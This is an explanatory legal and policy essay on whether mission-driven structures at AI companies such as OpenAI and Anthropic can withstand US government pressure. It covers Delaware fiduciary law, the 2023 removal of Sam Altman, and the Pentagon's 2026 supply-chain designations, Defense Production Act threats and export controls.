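# Can mission-driven corporate structures in AI companies withstand government coercion?

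## Why AI companies adopted unusual legal structures

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have unusual legal structures. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. These structures are called mission-driven because they give a stated public purpose some protection against the owners' wish for profit. Their designers were mainly concerned about pressure from investors. Since 2026, the United States government has also put pressure on AI companies. It wants to use their models, worries about who else might use them, and has powers over a company that no stockholder has. Whether mission-driven structures can also protect a company's purpose from a government is an open question.

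### Corporations, boards and stockholders

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Investors receive stock, which carries a claim on its profits and, usually, votes. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes a board of directors, rather than the stockholders, responsible for running the business, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The board hires the chief executive and can fire him or her.

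Directors manage other people's money, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on them, which are obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty requires directors to pursue the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders in good faith, and not to let their private interests interfere. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains that judges will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule.

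The Delaware courts' bluntest statement that directors must serve stockholders came in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The case concerned craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Its two controlling stockholders, who also sat on its board, wanted it to stay that way even after their deaths. They feared that eBay, a minority stockholder, would one day buy control and try to make more money from the site, so they adopted a rights plan, which makes it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to build up a large holding. Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He admired the two men's wish to serve the public, and remarked that no one would have been there to object had they been the only stockholders. But they had taken eBay's money into a for-profit corporation, and he wrote that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least" that directors promote the corporation's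 value for its stockholders.

Directors may give to charity or pay generous wages, provided they can rationally connect the expense to eventual stockholder value. But in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed a claim that the directors of Meta, the owner of Facebook, must weigh the harm their decisions do to the economy as a whole. He illustrated the problem with a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costly, clean one. If it picks the dirty one, its owners collect all of the extra profit, while other people breathe most of the smoke. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Regulation or a tax can correct them, but where the law does not, the directors of an ordinary corporation have no duty to make up for it.

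The duty to pursue stockholder returns is probably a default that a company can change. J S Liptrap, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), reads Laster's recent opinions as allowing a charter to set a different aim for directors, though the remarks were asides and do not bind later courts. Some scholars go further and hold that directors of ordinary Delaware companies may already treat workers or the public as ends in themselves. Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's highest court, disagreed in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II* (2017). He shared the scholars' hopes but pointed out that the statute lets only stockholders elect directors, vote on major transactions and sue over breaches of duty. His opponents cited Hobby Lobby, a retail company that follows the religious convictions of the family that owns it, as proof that a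 business may put something ahead of profit. Strine took the same example to show that a board follows whoever elects it. If he is right, a statement of purpose will do little by itself, and anyone who wants a company to keep to a mission has to change who holds power over its directors.

### What the founders feared

OpenAI began as an attempt to do without investors. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described it as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned that companies close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might race each other and leave no time for safety precautions. AGI is roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious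 project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. It set up a company under the nonprofit that would pay investors a capped return. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later explained that OpenAI capped returns because unlimited ones would give it an incentive to risk releasing something catastrophically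 dangerous.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, describes the fear in terms similar to Laster's factory example. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the larger a company's externalities, the less ordinary corporate governance can be expected to serve the general public. The paper expects AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large, ranging from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and notes that the law has not caught up. Anthropic adds that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, so the trust matters for the decisions in which they do.

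The main structures are public benefit corporations (PBCs) and oversight bodies, which hold legal powers over a company for the sake of its mission. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and the company that runs OpenAI's business became one in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's oversight body is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds about 26 percent of that company's equity and appoints its directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics with the power to elect a majority of the board. State attorneys general, who police charities, can also impose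 conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had secured concessions from OpenAI to keep its charitable assets for their intended purpose (Claims Journal, 2026).

Most of these devices follow Strine's advice and change who holds power, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, think is what makes them promising. They consider PBC status close to worthless on its own, because a company can claim to serve the public while pursuing profit. They also argue that no charter can solve the problem of competition. A careful company does humanity little good if Microsoft or Google presses ahead, and rivals promising higher profits will draw away both capital and engineers. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar, adds that even if a board is independent of investors, someone must make sure it keeps to the mission,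 and usually only state attorneys general, who are short of staff, can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors.

Pressure from investors also remains. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a public stock offering (Anthropic, 2026), which would bring in a much wider range of investors.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing for his return. On 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer and its supplier of computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new laboratory. The same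 day, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

The directors lost because the employees and the supplier that OpenAI could not do without were ready to leave, even though no court had overruled the board and no one had found a flaw in its authority. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who own a share of a company's future profits and can also cripple it by leaving. OpenAI's employees had large sums at stake. A sale of their stock that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and during the crisis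 outside investors had begun to back out of such sales. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off the servers. On this account, the designers of OpenAI's structure had protected the board from stockholders but given a share of the profits to employees and a supplier with far more leverage.

Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, conclude that nonprofit control was an illusion, which is too strong for the evidence. Like many writers, they treat the dismissal as a dispute over safety, but the board cited a lack of candour. The employees' letter called the directors incompetent and rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast, so some who signed may simply have thought the board was wrong. The Harvard chapter describes its own account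 of motives as speculation. The episode shows only that a board can have the legal power to make a decision and still be unable to sustain it, but even that is a problem for anyone who relies on legal powers.

### Why governments now press AI companies

An AI company needs staff, computing power, customers and capital. In 2023, the pressure on OpenAI's board came mostly through staff and computing power. A government can apply pressure through all four, and it has several reasons to do so.

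The most obvious government use of AI is military. Armed forces want software that can sift intelligence, plan operations and write code, and general-purpose models can do some of each. In 2024 McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned that governments might become the most dangerous actors if AI set off an arms race, since a state that badly wants the technology has little reason to restrain it. When Anthropic announced that the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would join the trust that oversees the company, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said it needed leaders who understood AI's effect on security and the balance of power between nations.

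States have a different kind of interest in AI models that are skilled at computer security. A model that can find weaknesses in a program helps the program's owner fix them, but it also helps intruders break in. Officials therefore want such a model for their own agencies, as well as a say in who else can have it and when. They see a company's decision about releasing it as a matter of national defence.

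Governments can also become dependent on a single AI company. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and an agency that has arranged its work around one of them cannot quickly switch. If that supplier forbids some use of its model, the ban can work like a private veto over public policy. Officials who answer to elected leaders can fairly object to that, whether or not the particular ban is justified. The lack of alternatives also gives the company bargaining power, which helps explain why a government might threaten a supplier when it would normally change vendors. Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two supply-chain laws to impose sanctions on Anthropic in 2026. The dispute was over the terms on which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department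 of War) could use the company's models.

### What it means to withstand

The question is whether a mission-driven structure helps an AI company withstand government coercion, meaning the use or threat of state power to make a company give up a choice that the law leaves to it. Coercion in this sense does not include lawful orders. A company may challenge a binding order in court, but if the order stands, the company must obey it regardless of its trust or charter. Delaware law explicitly forbids directors to break the law for profit, and a public mission does not permit them to break it either.

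A company withstands government coercion if it keeps its mission commitment under pressure, survives, and keeps its oversight arrangements intact. The commitment must be the one in force before the pressure began, because companies can rewrite their promises. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing states its mission without the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. Survival means that the company remains a going concern under its own direction, so losing even a large contract does not count as failure. Oversight is intact if the trust or foundation keeps its powers and still chooses its members freely.

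A company can refuse a government's demand and survive, yet lose the structure that protects its commitments. Suppose a firm called Larkfield has contracts that forbid customers to use its model to select targets for weapons, and a trust elects its board. A defence ministry threatens to bar every military supplier from dealing with Larkfield unless it drops the ban. Larkfield refuses. Its sales fall by a third, but it stays in business and keeps the ban. Its alarmed investors then use an override, a clause that lets them set aside the trust's authority, to take over the election of directors. Larkfield has not withstood the pressure, because the next board can drop the ban and the trust can no longer stop it.

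Even if a company withstood government coercion in every respect, its legal structure might not be the reason. A stubborn founder with a majority of the votes could hold out just as long in an ordinary corporation, as the owners of Hobby Lobby have kept to their religious aims without any special legal form. Crediting a trust or charter would require evidence that the duties it imposed, or the people it put in place, changed what the company did.

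## What counts as government coercion, and the legal powers behind it

Government coercion means forcing a company to give up a choice that is legally its own. Governments routinely limit what companies can do through taxes, building codes and hard bargaining over purchases, but little of this is coercion. In real disputes, people disagree about what counts as a threat and which choices the law leaves to an AI company.

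### Five kinds of pressure

Larkfield, the imaginary firm that forbids customers to select weapons targets with its model, could face several forms of pressure. The legislature might require AI suppliers to accept targeting work, and an order under that law would be a lawful command. The defence ministry might say that it will buy from a rival unless Larkfield drops the ban, which is hard bargaining of a kind open to any large customer. If the ministry threatens to stop its other suppliers from dealing with Larkfield, it is threatening a penalty for refusing. If it cancels a contract because Larkfield's chief executive criticised the minister in a newspaper, it is retaliating for speech, and may want only Larkfield's silence. An official might also telephone to say that a refusal would disappoint the minister. American lawyers call this jawboning, meaning pressure through requests, criticism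 or hints of consequences, without a binding order.

Penalties and retaliation count as coercion, but lawful commands and hard bargaining do not. Informal pressure counts only if it carries a credible threat. The difficult distinction is usually between a penalty and hard bargaining, because both leave the company with less than it had.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with, which philosophers call the baseline problem. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick held that a threat makes people worse off if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept, compared with the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean either what one would predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer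 compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the recipient prefers.

Predictions make a poor baseline for judging coercion in commerce. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, describes an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but has only made a worse offer, not a threat. A ministry that has renewed Larkfield's contract for five years and now wants better terms is in the merchant's position. In his book *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer preferred a moral baseline, based on what the person has a right to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also accepted that several baselines can be useful, depending on what is at issue.

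A legal baseline is the best fit for judging whether a state has coerced a company, because the issue is whether the state used public power properly. This baseline is the position the company would be in if officials used each power only for the purpose for which the legislature granted it. Larkfield has no right to the ministry's next contract, but it has a right to sell to anyone else who wants its product. The ministry is therefore making a worse offer if it withholds the contract, but imposing a penalty if it cuts Larkfield off from those other customers.

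This baseline has two drawbacks. First, a legislature can change it. If Congress passed a statute compelling what officials had only demanded, coercion would become lawful command, though the company would lose just as much. Second, the baseline ignores how much refusing would hurt the company, so it counts non-renewal of a contract as bargaining even when the firm has no other customer. Its advantage is that one can decide whether a company faced coercion without first deciding whether it should have given in.

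Officials' motives also matter. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most philosophical work since Nozick explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes. This explanation is too narrow for governments, because whether a government can lawfully end a contract may depend on its reason for doing so.

Real ultimatums combine these types of pressure. In February 2026, the Associated Press reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract. Officials also warned that they might designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Judged against a legal baseline, the threat to the contract was hard bargaining, while whether the other two threats were coercive depends on what the statutes allow.

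### How American courts draw the line

In American constitutional law, the baseline problem arises under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The government need not give anyone a grant or a contract, but it may not withhold one to make the recipient surrender a constitutional right. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government can decide what its programme pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. By that reasoning, the Pentagon has wide freedom to set terms for the models it buys, but much less freedom to demand that a company profess a view in the rest of its business.

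Contractors also have some protection from retaliation. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech can cover such a contractor, subject to the government's legitimate interests as a customer. The Court left open whether this protection extends to a company bidding for new work.

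The main case on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for the young. In the notices, the commission thanked the distributor in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police followed up with visits, and the distributor withdrew the books. The commission argued that it had only given advice, since it could not punish anyone itself. The Court looked at the notices' practical effect and held the scheme unconstitutional.

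*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a regulator with real powers. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who oversaw insurance in New York, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but may not coerce a third party in order to suppress someone's views. To tell persuasion from coercion, the justices considered the official's wording and tone, her authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

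All of these cases protect speech, and it is unclear whether a use restriction (a contract term that forbids certain uses of an AI company's model) counts as speech. The company can argue that it is taking a public stand on how people should use AI. The government can reply that the two sides are negotiating terms of sale. If the government is right, the company has to rely on the more ordinary rules that officials have only the powers the law gives them and must follow the procedures for using them.

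### Contract terms

An agency's simplest power is to choose what it buys and on what terms. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, without the vendor's own restrictions, though a company can decline to sign.

A company has less freedom after it signs a government contract. The government can usually end the contract for its own convenience, paying for the work done but not for the profit the company expected, and the company has no matching right. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that under standard procurement rules a contractor must keep working during a dispute and comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who runs the contract. The contractor can appeal those decisions, but stopping work in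 the meantime would probably breach the contract. Officials also grade each contractor at least once a year, and other agencies consult the grades when they award new work. Some AI agreements fall outside the standard rules, so a company's position depends on what it signed.

Trope's example of a safe exit is Google's departure from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that identifies objects in drone footage. After more than 3,000 of its employees objected, Google finished the work but did not seek the follow-on contracts. It later won other business from defence and intelligence agencies.

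The Pentagon may also want the right to change a model, not just use it. In August 2025 it published a strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems, including those it would need to modify and upgrade them, sometimes without the developer's involvement. If a company sold such rights, its contract could still restrict how the model is used, but the Pentagon could change the model's behaviour.

### Designating a supplier as a risk

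Two statutes let agencies exclude a supplier through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that the supplier endangers government systems. The Pentagon's own power comes from *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (10 U.S.C. 3252). That statute covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and military command. The risk must be that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it, but the statute does not define "adversary".

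The secretary of defense, or of one of the armed services, makes the decision after consulting procurement officials. The secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. Until December 2024, two senior officials also had to jointly recommend exclusion first, based on an intelligence official's risk assessment. Congress removed that requirement, so the secretary no longer needs anyone else's agreement.

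A designation under section 3252 can keep a supplier out of purchases for national security systems. The Pentagon can also direct a contractor working on such a system not to give the supplier a subcontract. The text does not cover what the contractor buys for the rest of its business. The supplier has no right to advance notice or a hearing. If the secretary restricts disclosure of the reasons, the supplier also cannot bring a bid protest, the usual challenge to a contract award. The statute mentions no other kind of lawsuit, so the supplier may still be able to sue on the grounds that the designation was unconstitutional or exceeded the secretary's powers.

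Congress created the other power in the *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act* (2018). It is now codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, and the head of any executive agency can use it. It covers ordinary information technology, including cloud services, and the risk may come from "any person", which plainly includes an American company.

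In return, the supplier gets more protection. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the exclusion. The supplier then has 30 days to respond before the agency head decides, and the agency must review its decision every year. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and let the supplier respond afterwards, but must notify Congress within seven days. The supplier can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision. The power expires at the end of 2033.

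The government has a serious argument that either statute could cover a vendor whose only offence is refusing certain uses. Unlike a steel mill, an AI company may keep updating its product after delivery, and officers cannot easily tell during an operation whether an update has changed how the model behaves. They have reason to worry if the company has already said that it disapproves of some missions. This reasoning fits section 4713 fairly well, but section 3252 would also require officials to call an American supplier an adversary.

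The argument is weaker when applied to the refusal itself. Both statutes deal mainly with hidden interference, whereas a use restriction is visible in the contract and the buyer can reject it. If the worry is later updates, the government could run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, which looks like a less intrusive measure. Quartz reports that the Pentagon invoked both statutes against Anthropic in letters dated 3 March 2026, the first time it had designated a domestic firm.

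### The Defense Production Act

While designations exclude a supplier, the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War, can force one to serve, and disobeying an order is a crime. The main powers of compulsion are in Title I. The president may use them when he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, and he can delegate them to agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the law also calls for findings that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

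*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates powers that people often confuse. Under a priority order, an AI company would have to serve the Pentagon before other customers, with the product it already sells. The government routinely issues priority orders, and nobody seriously disputes their legality.

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Officials used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but have barely used it since. Courts have rarely had to decide how far that power extends.

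#### Can it remove a use restriction?

If the government demands the same model without the company's use restrictions, the dispute would depend on whether a restriction is part of the product or only a term of sale. The government would argue that the software is identical with or without the clause. If a mill sold steel on condition that nobody made guns from it, few people would consider steel sold without that condition a different metal. An AI company would answer that it sells a continuing service, that the restrictions help define that service, and that it has never offered an unrestricted version to anyone.

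The DPA regulations help both sides. By default, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A usage policy that binds every customer looks like a regular term. But the Commerce Department can override these defaults, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language favors the government, though he reports that another analyst, Charlie Bullock, thinks neither side would win easily. The company's case would be stronger if it enforced the restriction through technical controls that it had to operate or rebuild, because removing them would mean changing the service.

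#### Can it compel a changed model?

Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is a much larger demand. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), cites an Axios report in which a senior defence official described forcing Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat as an attempt to force Anthropic to redesign its product's safety architecture.

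Some federal agencies have argued that the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets them make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily produce. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, counters that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended that. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports his view, because it directs judges to doubt that vague wording gives an agency vast power. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

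The nearest precedent is from 2016, when a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government would start from a better position under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which explicitly grants power over industry, than the FBI did under a general statute that lets courts issue supporting orders. Forced retraining would also raise a new constitutional question, because courts have not settled whether training a model to behave a certain way is expression. If it is, an order to remove a model's refusals to help with mass surveillance would make the company express something it rejects. Under current law, compelled retraining looks considerably harder to defend than compelled access on new terms.

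#### The value of an untested threat

A company that received an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days, because refusal could bring criminal charges. The government may not need to issue an order at all. Baker writes that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some negotiations. Uncertainty about what Title I covers also makes coercion harder to define. Warning a company about an order amounts to announcing a lawful command if Title I covers the demand, but is an attempt to coerce if it doesn't, and neither side can be sure which until a court rules.

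Threatening a company with both the DPA and a designation creates a legal problem for the government, because an agency that has just proposed to compel a company to keep supplying its product will struggle to show that no measure short of exclusion was available. Critics from different political camps make the broader claim that the two threats are contradictory. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a product cannot be both indispensable to national defence and a threat to it. But a product can be both, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a customer that depends on it.

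Title I of the DPA may soon change or lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that this stopgap law took effect when the president signed it. Congressional leaders were still negotiating a year-end package on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that existing laws, including the DPA, already let the government deal with AI threats, while experts told Fox News that nobody had tested such laws on the most advanced models.

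A few parts of the Act have no expiry date, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list the Title I powers among them. A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would renew the Act for five years and limit its priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters, making them harder for a president to invoke in a contract dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in February that Congress never meant the Act as a tool to "extort American companies".

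### Export controls and access before release

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Officials must act for reasons of national security or foreign policy. They can write general rules or notify one company by letter that a particular item now needs a licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to AI companies with international staff. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

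These controls do not regulate purely domestic use, but a licence requirement can still block a domestic release, because a model on the open internet also reaches users abroad. In June 2026 the department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. The company would have had difficulty overturning the order in court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge agency action. It could still have brought constitutional claims and argued that officials had exceeded their powers.

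The government has also asked companies to show it new models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company can therefore formally decline, but Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework by October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a participating company could also share a model with foreign governments.

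Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a company consented or was pressured. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was developing undisclosed safety measures with AI companies while those companies were proposing ways to keep their federal contracts. The companies may have agreed with every measure, but outsiders cannot judge without a record of what officials asked for and what they said would happen if a company refused.

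### Antitrust, tax and visas

The government could also hurt an AI company with powers that have nothing to do with AI. The antitrust authorities can investigate its deals and delay large mergers, though they need a court order to block one. The Internal Revenue Service can audit it. Immigration officials decide whether its foreign researchers may enter or stay, and courts seldom review a consulate's refusal of a visa. A September 2025 proclamation required a $100,000 payment for many new skilled-worker visas and let the homeland security secretary exempt an entire company. Officials can use this kind of discretion to reward companies that cooperate as well as to punish those that don't.

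Tax officials can also revoke the tax exemption of a charitable oversight body, such as the OpenAI Foundation, if they find that it no longer serves charitable purposes. The body would then have to contest the decision in court. Federal law bars the president and most cabinet members from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, but no equally explicit rule covers other agencies.

A company cannot ignore an audit or a merger investigation because it suspects retaliation. To prove retaliation, it must show that officials acted because of what it said, but they can usually point to some ordinary reason. Officials' public boasts or private messages about punishing the company may therefore decide whether it has a case.

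### Three hard cases

When a government declines to renew a contract, the supplier loses something it had no right to keep. The Center for American Progress cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that cancelling the contract would have been the Pentagon's normal response to an unresolvable dispute with Anthropic. R Street likewise argues that the Pentagon could simply have declined to renew. Ending the contract in either way is hard bargaining rather than coercion, even if the supplier is right about the disputed clause.

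Non-renewal can become coercion if officials use it to punish a company's speech outside the contract, or if they refuse to consider the company for unrelated work until it gives in. According to Trope, though, the Pentagon usually continues to consider bids from companies after a contract dispute. Trope's example is the dispute with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, whose contract the Pentagon ended in 1991 because they had defaulted on building a stealth aircraft.

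The government can attack a vendor more directly by barring its other customers from using it. In February 2026, Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On a Lawfare podcast, Benjamin Wittes compared this to a secondary boycott, which puts pressure on a target by punishing those who deal with it, and Rozenshtein agreed. The ban could have reached very widely. R Street notes, for example, that Amazon, which sells cloud services to the government, had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic.

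The government can reasonably keep a product it distrusts out of its weapons, including parts built by subcontractors, and the designation statutes allow this if officials make the required findings. But a defence contractor's use of Claude to write advertisements for its civilian aircraft does not affect the safety of a weapons system. A ban that broad blocks sales the vendor had a legal right to make to willing customers, and if the government uses it to win a contract dispute, it penalises the vendor for refusing.

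In the third case, a security agency asks Larkfield to voluntarily pause research that might help criminals break into banks. The agency may have secret information about the danger, and Larkfield may be glad to learn of it. Governments routinely make such requests. It would be odd to call this one coercion merely because the agency is powerful, since almost every federal request to an AI company comes from a body that could hurt the company.

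The request becomes coercive if officials link it, even implicitly, to a consequence they have no right to impose, such as losing unrelated contracts. Under the tests in *Vullo*, a court can consider tone, authority and how the recipient understood the message, although the tests apply most directly to attempts to suppress speech. If the government has just punished another company for refusing, a polite request will sound more threatening to Larkfield, perhaps without anyone intending it. Larkfield could ask the agency to put the request in writing, with its legal basis and a statement that refusal will not affect other business. An agency that only wants to persuade can easily give that assurance.

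The powers differ as follows in the pressure they exert and in the room they leave for refusal.

| Power | Type of pressure | May the company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| New contract terms | Hard bargaining | Yes, before signing |
| Ending or not renewing a contract | Hard bargaining; retaliation if the reason is protected speech | It can refuse the terms on offer but cannot insist on a contract |
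| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lawful command to contractors if the findings are sound; a penalty if officials use it to win a dispute | It may keep its terms and lose the work; contractors must obey valid directions |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Same as under section 3252 | Same, but with 30 days to object first unless the matter is urgent |
| DPA priority order for an existing product | Lawful command | No, except on grounds in the regulations |
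| DPA order to drop restrictions or retrain a model | Disputed: lawful command or coercion | Uncertain until a court rules, and refusal risks prosecution |
| Export licence requirement | Lawful command; a penalty if officials use it to extract something unrelated | No, unless a court sets it aside |
| Access to models before release | Informal pressure | Yes, on paper |
| Antitrust, tax and visa decisions | Lawful command in ordinary use; a penalty or retaliation if aimed at a refusal or at speech | It must obey valid orders but may refuse an unrelated demand behind them |
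| Request for a voluntary pause | Informal pressure; coercion if a threat stands behind it | Yes |

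## What each mission-protecting structure can and cannot do

Even when a company may lawfully refuse an official's demand, someone inside it must have the authority to refuse and keep it long enough for the refusal to matter. Mission-driven structures assign that authority. Comparing them requires asking who holds each power, which decisions it covers, who can enforce it, and who can take it away.

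### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Section 362 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter and to intend to operate responsibly and sustainably. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document Anthropic filed as a step before selling stock to the public, states Anthropic's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

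Section 365 requires the board to balance this benefit against the other interests at stake, but makes the duty very hard to breach. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of that decision. A board can therefore turn down a military contract worth billions and give the public benefit as its reason, or accept the contract and argue that the revenue will pay for safety research, and have little to fear from its stockholders in either case.

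Directors of an ordinary corporation have similar protection under the business judgment rule, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars consider PBC status nearly redundant for this reason. The difference is mostly in the reasons directors can openly give for refusing government work. PBC directors can cite harm to the public as their only reason, while ordinary directors must explain how refusing serves stockholder value, for example by keeping engineers who would otherwise quit.

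Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it trades on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The lower threshold has applied to Anthropic since it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, had put the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, plaintiffs would need $30 billion of stock to sue a private company but only $2 million to sue a listed one.

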